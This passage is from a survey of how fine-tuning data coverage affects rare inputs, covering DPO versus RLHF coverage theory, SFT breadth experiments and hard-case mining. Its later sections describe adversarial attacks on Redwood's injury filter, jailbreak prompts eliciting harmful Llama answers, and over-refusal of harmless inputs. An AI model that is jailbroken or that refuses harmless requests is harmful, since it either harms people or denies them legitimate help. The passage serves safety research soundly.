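Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation's frequency is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the model gets wrong lowers accuracy by about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on singletons gets nine in ten wrong, which lowers accuracy by roughly 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15% here, since many subpopulations never appear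 in the data.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The learner can't tell in advance which subpopulations are common.
- Subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n make up a good part of the data between them. Without this, τ is negligible.
- For many examples, the rest of the data doesn't reveal the label.
- Getting one member of a subpopulation right makes the model likely to get the others right.

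Some evidence for the theory comes from image classification. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) found that the training images a network had memorized were a mixture of mislabeled images, outliers, and correctly labeled but unusual images. Removing the memorized images lowered test accuracy significantly. Feldman and Zhang also found many pairs in which one memorized training image accounted for the network's success on a similar-looking test image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can also combine what they memorize from rare examples.

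The theory's assumption about labels is doubtful for fine-tuning. A pretrained model has probably seen many decimal commas, so it may need no example, or only one to bring out what it already knows, as InstructGPT's handling of other languages suggests. The theory also concerns classification, where each input has one right label, and according to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how well such settings represent typical datasets. The theory applies best to facts that a model can't infer, such as how one company numbers its invoices.

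Feldman's conclusion is compatible with that of Sagawa and colleagues, though the two seem to clash. Feldman argues that limiting memorization reduces accuracy, most of all on rare groups, while Sagawa and colleagues improved accuracy on the rarest groups by preventing the network from fitting every training example. With ordinary training, their penalty did hurt accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, as Feldman would expect. It helped only in combination with group DRO, and in a case where the rare pictures shared a pattern with the common ones, since a water bird looks much the same on land. A model does better to learn such a shared pattern than to memorize, but it has to memorize rare cases that have no pattern in common with the rest.

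### Coverage of answers

For gaps in the answers that preference data contain, learning theorists use a measure called the coverage coefficient. Let μ(y|x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x in the process that generated the data, and π(y|x) its probability under the model that training produces. Then

C = the largest value of π(y|x) / μ(y|x) over all prompts x and answers y

If an answer had probability 0.001 in the data and the trained model gives it half the time, the ratio is 500. The ratio is infinite if the model ever gives an answer that had no chance of appearing in the data.

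The ratio matters because training controls errors only on answers like those in the data. Let err(y) be the size of the error in the learned reward for answer y. Its average over the model's own answers is

Σ π(y) err(y) = Σ μ(y) × [π(y)/μ(y)] × err(y) ≤ C × (average error on the data)

With C = 500, an average error of 0.01 on the data could become an average error of 5 on the answers the model gives.

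Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used this idea to compare DPO with RLHF. They call DPO offline because it trains only on stored pairs, and RLHF online because the model generates new answers during training. Both methods aim to maximize the same quantity, in which π_ref is the reference model, usually the one that SFT produced:

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

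KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over answers sampled from the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Song and colleagues assume that the stored answers come from the reference model. Global coverage then means that C stays below some limit for every model that training could conceivably produce. Partial coverage requires this only for models within a certain KL distance of the reference model. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the data, they prove that

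- DPO falls short of the best achievable J by at most a constant times C_global × √ε
- RLHF falls short by at most a constant times C_partial × √ε, provided that the reward model's scores have a fixed limit

C_partial is never larger than C_global and can be much smaller. If global coverage fails, DPO has no guarantee at all.

### An example with three answers

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the only possible answers are to blot it with cold water, scrub it with salt, or pour on bleach. The reference model produces each of the first two answers half the time and never produces the third, so no preference pair includes bleach. Labelers prefer blotting to scrubbing 80% of the time.

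For each pair, DPO's loss is

−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Set β to 1. Since π_ref is equal for blotting and scrubbing, it cancels, and the loss depends only on the ratio π(blot)/π(scrub). The best ratio is 4, matching the labelers' 80:20 split. Many models have that ratio:

| Blot | Scrub | Bleach | Average DPO loss | KL from the reference model |
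|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.500 | 0.19 |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.500 | infinite |
| 8% | 2% | 90% | 0.500 | infinite |

The DPO loss doesn't include the probability of recommending bleach, so a model that recommends it nine times in ten can fit the training data as well as a sensible model.

The loss fixes only the difference between two rewards, but the problem would remain even if DPO learned their absolute values to within a small error. Song and colleagues' proof assumes that it does and reaches the same conclusion. If the reward that the model implies for each of the two known answers is too low by 0.1, the mean squared error is only 0.01. Both probabilities are then multiplied by e^(−0.1), which lowers them to 72.4% and 18.1%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to bleach.

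RLHF avoids this because it samples from the current model. Once the model starts suggesting bleach, those suggestions appear in the samples, and the KL term penalizes them heavily because they are so unlikely under the reference model. The protection comes entirely from this penalty. The reward model was trained on no comparisons involving bleach, so its score for bleach may be badly wrong.

How much the penalty helps depends on β. Suppose the reference model does suggest bleach once in 1,000 answers, no pair includes it, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above blotting. With β = 1, the model that maximizes J suggests bleach about 1.2% of the time. With β = 0.1, it suggests bleach almost every time. Song and colleagues acknowledge that partial coverage always holds with some finite coefficient, but that this coefficient can be enormous. In their experiments with a hybrid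 method, they set β to 0.05.

The theorem against DPO is also a worst-case result. It shows that some model with a good DPO loss behaves terribly, but training may never reach that model. Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so global coverage technically holds for them, but the coefficient is so large that the guarantee is useless.

Real models also treat similar answers similarly. If a model has learned from other pairs that harsh chemicals ruin fabrics, it may rate bleach correctly without having seen it in this context. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 possible answers that shared 16 features. The preference pairs covered 50 of the answers and left out the best one, yet both DPO and an online method raised its probability. In another simulation, where the answers shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen answers regardless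 of how good they were.

### HyPO and fresh labels

Song and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), combines DPO's loss on stored pairs with a KL penalty on new answers generated by the current model. The new answers need no labels or reward model, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities that the current and reference models assign to them. In the carpet example, HyPO would rule out the lower two rows of the table.

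The experiments compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and three training runs for each method. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's win rate was 50.5%, against 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference model was 49, against 69 for DPO. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the difference in win rates was smaller, 46.4% against 42.2%, and runs of the same method varied by about 2.5 points. HyPO still won less often than PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, so the KL penalty probably doesn't explain all of RLHF's advantage.

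Results on general chat were more mixed. With Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct as the starting model, HyPO won 30.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for answer length, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the original model. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also penalized long answers in these runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term. HyPO took 18 hours to train, compared with 3 for DPO.

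HyPO discourages unfamiliar answers without testing whether they are good. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) go further in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* and collect new labels. They define "online" more strictly, classing PPO with a fixed reward model as an offline method that also needs preference data covering all prompts and answers. No dataset can provide that, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. They instead alternate between generating answers with the current model, getting preferences on them from people or an external model, and training again. A label on a single pair that includes bleach would correct the reward itself. This loop resembles hard-case mining, except that the new pairs come from whatever the updated model generates and needn't be its mistakes.

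### Replacing the maximum with a probability

A coefficient based on the single worst ratio is a blunt tool, since one strange answer can make it infinite. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a probability instead. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = P( π_data(y|x) / π_model(y|x) ≥ N )

for prompts and answers drawn from the data's distribution. It measures how often the model makes an answer from the data at least N times less likely than it was there, so a low value is good. The ratio is upside down compared with Song and colleagues' because it measures whether the model can still produce the good answers in the data. Chen and colleagues prove that a low profile is necessary and sufficient for success with best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates N answers and a reliable check picks the best.

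The new measure has its own weakness, because it can hide a model's failure to produce rare answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 in the data's distribution is of a rare kind, and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the training set has none of that kind. If it has none, a model that matches the frequencies in its training set will give the rare answer zero probability, which makes the KL divergence from the data infinite. The coverage profile, however, is at most 0.001. That is a much more sensible summary of average performance, but it gives almost no weight to the rare answer, which this model won't produce however often someone samples it.

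Chen and colleagues also found that standard training metrics can miss such losses. In an experiment on finding paths in graphs, the KL divergence kept improving during training while the coverage profile sometimes got worse. Developers who keep the version with the lowest validation loss may therefore keep one that has lost some good but uncommon answers. Chen and colleagues propose comparing the saved versions in pairs. For each version, developers would count the test examples on which a rival gives the recorded answer at least N times as much probability. They would then keep the version whose highest count against any rival is lowest.

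### Rare prompts are a separate problem

All of these ratios compare answers to the same prompt. Song and colleagues take their maximum only over prompts that can occur in training and evaluate the final model on the same distribution of prompts. So a dataset could cover every possible answer to every training prompt and still provide no guarantee for a kind of prompt it doesn't contain.

Chen and colleagues make the same assumption and note that relaxing it requires a further coefficient for the mismatch between prompts. If d(x) is the frequency of a prompt in use and ρ(x) its frequency in training, the combined ratio is

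[d(x) / ρ(x)] × [π(y|x) / μ(y|x)]

Suppose questions about lab reports make up 1% of use but 0.01% of the training prompts. The first factor is then 100, so the guarantee is 100 times weaker for a given average error, even if the answers match perfectly. For a kind of prompt that never appears in training, the ratio is infinite.

Matching the prompts to real use doesn't remove the problem either, because ε is an average over prompts. If the mean squared reward error is 0.01 overall, all of it could come from 1% of prompts, with a mean squared error of 1 on those prompts. An error of 1 in one answer's score is enough to reverse a preference that 70% of labelers share.

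Online sampling doesn't close this gap. HyPO generates new answers, but only to prompts in the stored dataset. The model's behavior on other prompts depends on how well it generalizes from the prompts it has seen. These theorems don't predict that generalization, and researchers have had to measure it by training models on broader and narrower data.

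## Experiments that change the breadth of supervised fine-tuning data

Researchers can measure the value of breadth by training the same model on two SFT datasets of equal size, one broad and one narrow, and testing both versions on inputs that only the broad dataset covers. Few published experiments do all of this. Some change the amount of data along with its breadth, and many report only an average score, which can rise without any improvement on rare inputs.

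### Varied and uniform prompts in LIMA

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 examples. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. To find out which properties of the data mattered, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa on separate sets of 2,000 examples. One set came from Stack Exchange, a network of forums on subjects from programming to cooking, and another came from wikiHow, where every title is a "how to" question. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded five answers per test prompt for helpfulness, and the model trained on Stack Exchange had a significantly higher average score.

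The wikiHow and Stack Exchange sets had the same number of examples, but the wikiHow set probably contained more text. In LIMA's main dataset, wikiHow answers averaged 1,811 tokens and Stack Exchange answers about 525. The wikiHow model's lower score may therefore partly reflect the style of the long articles it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the sources may differ in ways other than diversity. They report only the average score for this comparison, so the Stack Exchange model's gain could have come entirely from common kinds of question.

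Two further comparisons used the same grading. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on the six-point scale. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no visible difference, but all the extra examples came from Stack Exchange, so they may have added few new kinds of input.

Zhou and colleagues looked at some groups of test prompts separately for the 65-billion-parameter model. It failed on 6 of 50 randomly chosen test prompts and on 4 of 20 prompts with no related format in the training data. They took this as a sign that it generalizes well, but 4 failures in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The training data included 13 harmful or toxic prompts, and the model gave unsafe answers to 4 of the 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

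### Removing whole sources from Tulu 3

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on a much larger SFT dataset. The developers collected 23.3 million candidate prompts and ended up with 939,344 examples, according to *Fixing It in Post* (2025). They then removed one part of the data at a time and retrained an 8-billion-parameter model after each removal.

| Data removed | Average of 12 scores | Largest drop on one test |
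|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | |
| WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) | 58.9 | Open-ended chat, 12.4 to 7.5 |
| Safety data | 58.0 | Safety, 93.1 to 74.7 |
| Persona data (synthetic prompts for particular skills) | 58.6 | Precise instructions, 72.8 to 53.6 |
| Mathematics data | 58.2 | School mathematics problems, 76.2 to 64.1 |

These drops in the average are probably real, since five training runs that differed only in their random seed had averages between 59.8 and 60.1. But the Tulu 3 team doesn't mention replacing the removed examples, so the datasets apparently became smaller as well as narrower.

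Without the persona data, the model scored 19.2 points lower on the test of precise instructions, such as those about length or format. That test accounts for the whole drop in the average, because the other eleven scores rose slightly on balance.

The Tulu 3 team also varied the amount of data while keeping the mix roughly constant. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they found that the average score kept improving up to the full dataset. Scores on school mathematics rose substantially, but scores on a test of truthfulness fell. The two results needn't conflict, because more examples from a broad mix can add inputs and skills that more examples from one website don't. The tests also differed, and a general helpfulness grade may not reflect improvements in arithmetic.

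### Fixed budgets in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies usually fix the number of examples and vary how to choose them. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built datasets of equal size, such as 10,000 examples, from a pool of 117,000. They tried six ways of controlling diversity, at three levels of detail for both instructions and responses. Diversity at the two coarser levels improved performance, but diversity at the finest level in the responses correlated most strongly with performance and gave the best results. A study that varied only the prompts would have missed this benefit. Their main finding concerns overall performance and doesn't show a gain on rare inputs.

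Choosing fine-tuning examples for diversity doesn't reliably beat choosing them at random. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) compares several selection rules at two budgets. Training on 3,000 random examples from a pool of 13,500 gave an average score of 36.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A rule that weighted examples by task diversity reached 37.1, and one that picked examples far apart from one another reached 39.0. With 6,000 examples, both rules were within 0.2 points of random selection. Training on the entire pool gave 34.0, which was worse than training on the 3,000 random examples. These averages don't show which tasks improved.

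Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, aimed more directly at the tail. Their method, PASS, groups reference examples into "concepts", checks how well the pretrained model handles each one, and selects more training examples for those it handles less well. The researchers chose 5,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,932 and fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. With Mistral and 5,000 examples, PASS scored 51.5 and random selection scored 49.3. With Qwen and 10,000 examples, both scored 65.6.

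A closer test of the idea compared PASS with a version that divided the budget equally among the five capabilities tested. PASS scored 0.26 to 0.56 points higher. That gain is small compared with the effect of changing the method's penalty for choosing similar examples. Halving the penalty gave a score of 50.96, and doubling it gave 52.21. Wang and colleagues designed PASS for poorly supported concepts, but the main results are a single average over five capabilities, so the improvement could have come from well-supported concepts.

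Two other studies from 2026 suggest that diversity helps, but that other factors matter too. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that removing the diversity steps from its selection method lowered the results on every dataset and model tested, but the selected subset still beat the full data. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) compared three ways of dividing 150,000 examples among mathematics, code and everything else. Allocating examples according to how much each domain had improved benchmark scores gave the highest average, 60.99, beating allocation by the number of distinct clusters of meaning in each domain, which is a more direct measure of breadth. But the study used benchmarks both to set the winning allocation and to evaluate it, so a kind of request that no benchmark includes would have had no influence on either step.

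### Testing on what the training data left out

A more direct approach is to train without one kind of input and then test on that kind. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) did this for models that compare pairs of headlines. For each of four formats (questions, numbers, quotations and the first person), the researchers removed every training pair that contained the format and tested on pairs with it. The classifier dropped 2.1 points when its training data had no headlines with numbers, but noise could explain its losses on the other three formats. A language model with a small trainable adapter showed no clear loss on any of the four.

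Those results by slice suggest that a missing surface format needn't matter much, perhaps because a headline with a number otherwise resembles one without. But the study had limited power and could reliably detect a difference between the losses of the two kinds of predictor only if it exceeded 4.0 to 7.3 points, depending on the format. Predicting how an audience will respond to headlines is also a much narrower job than an assistant's.

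Leaving tasks out of the training data can matter more than leaving out formats. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from a score of 22.2% to 60.5% on Banking77, where a model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories, but that gains transferred little to task domains missing from the training data. Adding long documents to the training mix restored a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long inputs and doubled the smallest model's.

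Some skills do carry over. In *NebulaExp-8B*, a model trained on 150,000 long examples with no dedicated mathematics or code outscored the non-reasoning mode of Qwen's own 8-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. *NebulaExp-8B* suggests that the long, logically structured text taught the model habits of sustained reasoning. InstructGPT's handling of code and languages other than English also suggested that skills can carry over.

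Even within one task, a model can perform poorly on some wordings of the instruction. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) used ten paraphrases of an instruction, none identical to one used in training, to test models that rank search results. Before SFT, the ranking score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 across the paraphrases. SFT's effect on this spread varied with the model's size and the instruction used in training. The study reports results for each paraphrase separately, so readers can see the worst one.

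### Missing knowledge and missing examples

A model can fail on a rare request because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because its fine-tuning data never showed it how to use that knowledge. A few examples can fix the second problem. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA on 1,000 single questions and answers, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. After they added 30 example dialogues and retrained it from the pretrained model, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. In another experiment, adding six examples with unusual formatting requirements greatly improved its answers to prompts that specified a structure. It could write a marketing plan with the requested headings, although no training example contained a marketing plan.

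Thirty dialogues can't have taught the model much about the world. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. The evidence fits this view well for dialogue and formatting. It is weaker for rare facts, since the conversation test used only ten conversations and the formatting test was preliminary and used "a few questions".

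Wang and colleagues give a formula for how the model's starting point affects the number of examples it needs. They treat SFT as shifting support from rival ways of answering to the right one. Let

B = log(pretrained support for the strongest rival / pretrained support for the target)

They call B the prior barrier. If B is positive, and the dataset also exceeds a minimum size that depends on the problem, a sufficient number of examples is

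n = (8/ε) × [B + log(1/(mδ))]

Here ε is the average evidence each example provides for the target over its closest rival, m measures the pretrained support near the target, and δ is the support for rivals that one is willing to tolerate afterwards. Suppose a rival starts with 100 times as much support and ε is 0.1. The barrier is then log 100, or 4.6, which adds about 370 examples to the sufficient number. (A real model may need fewer, because the formula gives an upper limit.)

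When the missing item is an isolated fact, the evidence per example matters more than the barrier. Examples about other companies' invoices provide no evidence about how one particular company numbers its own, so ε is close to zero and no quantity of them will help. Similarly, in *LLM-as-Jev*, scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and TriviaQA, stayed almost flat regardless of the amount of data. *LLM-as-Jev* concludes that fine-tuning can't add knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. But the training mix didn't cover either test, so the experiment shows only that training on other tasks doesn't supply the missing facts. Examples that contain those facts might still teach them.

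A model can also learn a rare fact and still leave it out of its answers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the causes of missing rare facts at each stage, from pretraining to generation. Pretraining may give a rare fact too little weight for the model to learn it. A model that has learned the fact may still give a generic answer or refuse if human feedback rewarded caution, or the method of choosing tokens may filter out the right word. These causes need different repairs. A simple first test is to supply the fact in the prompt. If the model still answers badly, the problem is probably something other than missing knowledge.

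*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 16 small language models on sentences such as "The boat is sleeping on the mat", which a model should find less likely than the same sentence with "cat" in place of "boat". It grouped words by how often each had appeared in pretraining. Accuracy fell for rare words by about 21 percentage points in models trained on 10 million words and 16 points in those trained on 100 million, averaged over three kinds of test. Adding retrieved text to the prompt improved almost all the models' grasp of meaning but not their grammar, so missing information explained only part of the failure.

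Algayres and colleagues also found that models trained on the larger corpus did better than those trained on less data, even when comparing words the models had seen equally often. The broader data apparently helped them learn more from the same small number of examples. The experiment involved pretraining rather than SFT, but the result is a reason not to judge coverage of a rare item only by counting its examples.

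### Training-time markers in Treasure Hunt

Developers can also try to get more out of the rare examples they already have. In *Treasure Hunt*, D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) labeled their training data with markers, short tags for properties such as task, domain, length and quality. They derived some markers from simple rules or existing dataset information and used a language model to assign others. They put markers in both the prompts and the answers, but left some out during training so that the model would learn to work without them.

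At test time, the model can infer the markers for itself, or a user can set them. If m stands for a set of markers, the process is roughly

P(answer | prompt) = sum over m of P(m | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, m)

Given a request to repair a program, the model might first infer the marker for code repair and then write the kind of answer it associates with that marker. Setting the marker by hand removes the risk of a wrong inference. This may help with rare tasks because a shared marker connects scattered examples that otherwise look different.

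The average win rate rose by 5.7%, which Cohere Labs (2025), the research group behind the work, says was measured on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of open-ended answers. In underrepresented domains the gain was over 9.1%. D'souza and colleagues also report a relative improvement of up to 14.1% on underrepresented tasks such as code repair, enough to raise a score of 50 to about 57. Unlike most studies of SFT data, this one reports results by slice, and the rarer slices gained more than the average.

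Those slices are rare in the training data, but not necessarily in use. Some of the gains also depend on whether the user sets the markers. In a test of instructions about answer length, the baseline model broke the limit 36.6% of the time. D'souza and colleagues report that this fell to 24.7% when their model inferred the markers and to 1.3% when they set the markers themselves. The reported improvement of 35.3 percentage points is the drop from 36.6% to 1.3%, so about two thirds of it required someone to specify the marker. A user who sends an unusual request without knowing about markers gets the smaller benefit. Markers also can't help with a kind of input that has no training examples.

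### How model-generated data can lose rare cases

Writing varied examples by hand is slow, so developers often have another model write them. GPT-4o, for instance, answered many of the prompts in Tulu 3's fine-tuning data. Rare answers can disappear in this process even if the model generating the data can produce them.

If a model gives a valid answer 0.1% of the time, 1,000 rollouts have a 37% chance of missing it. If they do, a second model that matches their frequencies will never give the answer, and neither will any model trained only on the second model's output. When each new model is trained this way on 1,000 rollouts from the previous one, the chance that the answer has vanished is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. The average frequency across many experiments stays at 0.1%, because the answer becomes more common in the few where it survives.

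Common ways of choosing tokens systematically reduce or remove rare answers. Zhou and colleagues sampled their test answers at a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely tokens. It would cut a token's probability from 1% to 0.14% if the only alternative had the other 99%. They also used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% probability, so it would eliminate the 1% token. These settings can make individual answers more coherent, but a dataset generated with them would leave out some rare answers however large it was.

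According to Algayres and colleagues, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that language models lose variety when trained repeatedly on their own output, an effect now known as model collapse. Algayres and colleagues also cite Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) for a related effect on vocabulary, in which generated text overuses frequent words and underuses rare ones.

The main reply is that developers can keep their real data. Suppose every new training set contains the original 1,000 real examples as well as 1,000 generated ones. An unusual answer that appeared once in the real data then makes up at least one in 2,000 examples, half its original frequency, even if the model never generates it. If the answer was missing from the original data, keeping that data won't bring it back, but collecting new data might. Five fresh batches of 1,000 real examples would have a 99.3% chance of including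 it at least once. But the model may not learn an answer that appears only once in the training data, especially when average loss gives it so little weight.

Developers can also make generated prompts more varied by using real documents. *FineInstructions* (2026) combines such documents with instruction templates. The researchers generated about 1.08 billion instructions from 4.3 million templates, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of the total. The number of different templates rose roughly with the number of documents to the power 0.24, so ten times as many documents would add variety slowly, giving only about 1.7 times as many templates. Template counts measure the coverage of inputs, but they don't show that a model trained on the instructions does better on rare requests.

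Synthetic data can help with neglected kinds of input when developers know which examples to generate. The Tulu 3 team identified the skills on which its earlier model lagged and created synthetic persona data for them. Removing that data caused the largest single drop in performance in the team's experiments.

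## Experiments that train on mined hard prompts

Hard-case mining collects individual inputs that the model gets wrong, so it is finer-grained than the Tulu 3 team's search for weak skills. In the experiments below, training on these inputs usually reduced the kinds of failures the researchers had mined, but it could also make a model worse on other inputs. In safety training, it could cause over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

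### Redwood's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to build a filter that would almost never fail. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and the filter had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. The researchers treated every injury the filter missed as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

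Ziegler and colleagues first trained a classifier on 166,210 labeled snippets based on fan fiction. Contractors then wrote adversarial examples, which were snippets constructed to contain an injury but be scored as safe by the classifier. GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce more. In a third round, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round, replacing ordinary snippets with the new examples so that the training set stayed the same size. By the end it contained 18,910 adversarial examples.

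With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes, although the last figure has a 95% interval of 31 to 67.

Performance on ordinary stories didn't change noticeably. Among 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and one intermediate version missed three. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so a large change in either direction could have gone undetected. People mine for failures because random sampling finds them so slowly. It would have taken about 50,000 randomly sampled, labeled snippets to find each failure of the original classifier, while a contractor with the tool needed a quarter of an hour.

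The low miss rate was due largely to a strict threshold. The filter rejected any snippet with a score above roughly 0.2%, which threw out about a quarter of the harmless ones. Raters saw almost no loss of quality, because the generator could propose another sentence. An assistant that refused a quarter of harmless requests would annoy its users much more.

Redwood's team later judged its first public account of the project too positive. It had hoped for a filter in which nobody could find a failure, but had only doubled the time needed to find one. One researcher using the tool produced a blatant failure in about 40 minutes. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize signs of the contractors' examples. Many contractors had reused a few simple tricks, and the team updated the model only once during the last round of attacks. More frequent retraining might have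 forced the contractors to find new tricks.

### Questions written to fool a model

Redwood's clearest gains were on attacks like those in its training data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested performance on other data. They showed crowdworkers the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles and asked them to write five questions about each and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned some workers to write ordinary questions and others to write questions meant to fool a model, with a bonus of 15 cents for each success. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to trick a model may write different questions anyway.

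Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. For each passage, every set had as many questions as had fooled BERT, an early language model. The first set contained the questions that had fooled BERT, the second contained a random selection of the same writers' questions, whether or not those had fooled BERT, and the third contained ordinary questions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from RoBERTa, a related model, after training on each set.

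| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random selection from the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP (also collected adversarially) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

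Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on most others. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, ordinary questions produced significantly better results than adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

Training only on the questions that fooled BERT made results worse still. On TriviaQA, RoBERTa scored 6.3 points lower than when it was trained on a random selection of questions from the same writers. One likely reason is that the bonus changed what people asked about. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Workers had apparently noticed that BERT was good at dates and stopped asking about them. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since a model that answers correctly appears to fail if the worker marked the wrong answer.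 Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and discarded the work of unreliable writers, but some errors probably remained.

The usual advice is to mix mined cases with ordinary data, which helped more on some datasets than others. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 23,100 questions from the original training set, the disadvantage of training on questions that fooled BERT shrank from 5.7 points to 1.9 on BioASQ, but only from 10.0 to 9.2 on TriviaQA.

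These models are tiny by current standards, and each did one narrow job. An assistant that already answers questions about dates well may keep that ability after some training on arithmetic. But the experiment is unusually well controlled, and it shows that a set of examples a model gets wrong can be poor training data even when people wrote every example for the purpose.

### Measuring hardness with a model's own rollouts

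Human adversaries are slow and expensive, and they repeat themselves. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) instead used the model's own answers to identify hard prompts. They took 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes prompts designed to get harmful answers from models that would refuse a plain request. They used two Meta models that had already been through safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The figures below are for the 8B model unless otherwise noted.

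The model answered each prompt 64 times, with tokens sampled at random, which made 320,000 rollouts in total. Three automatic judges (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3) labeled every rollout, and a rollout counted as harmful if at least two of them said so. The harmful rate of a prompt p is then

hr(p) = (number of harmful rollouts) / 64

It estimates the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces a harmful answer when the model answers it once.

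Of the 5,000 prompts, 2,607 never produced a harmful answer and 5 always did. Gupta and colleagues call the other 2,388, where 0 < hr(p) < 1, the eligible pool. Each has some failures to learn from and at least one acceptable answer to use as a training target. The model failed less than 5% of the time on 741 of them, and 60% of the time or more on only 239.

For each eligible prompt, Gupta and colleagues picked one of the acceptable rollouts at random as the target. The model learns from its own better answers, so nobody has to write the targets. But the method can't use the five prompts that failed every time, which are the hardest by its own measure. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could supply answers for these.

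The harmful rate also measures only how often the model fails on a prompt, so a prompt that regularly elicits mildly offensive responses ranks above one that occasionally elicits dangerous ones. The ranking doesn't reflect how often people send either prompt.

### Prompts with no failures in 64 rollouts

The 2,607 prompts with no harmful answers in 64 rollouts aren't necessarily safe. Solving (1 − p)^64 = 0.05, the calculation behind the rule of three, gives p ≈ 4.6%, so a prompt that produces a harmful answer about one time in 22 still has a 5% chance of 64 clean rollouts. A prompt with a true rate of 1% has a 53% chance of a clean record, so this search misses such prompts slightly more often than it finds them.

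The prompts with no failures can't all have rates near 4.6%, though, because then almost all of them would have failed at least once. The roughly 466 prompts that failed exactly once give a rough estimate of the average rate. A single failure is equally likely to occur on any of the 64 rollouts, so about 7 of those prompts would have failed only on the last one. Before that rollout, about 2,614 prompts had no failures, and 7 failures among them is a rate of about 0.3%. Someone who sent a typical prompt from this group a thousand times might expect two or three harmful answers. A few prompts could still have rates much higher than the average.

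The judges' errors also matter at such low rates, because one wrong majority label in 64 is enough to make a safe prompt eligible. Some of the 466 prompts may therefore never have failed.

### Five training sets

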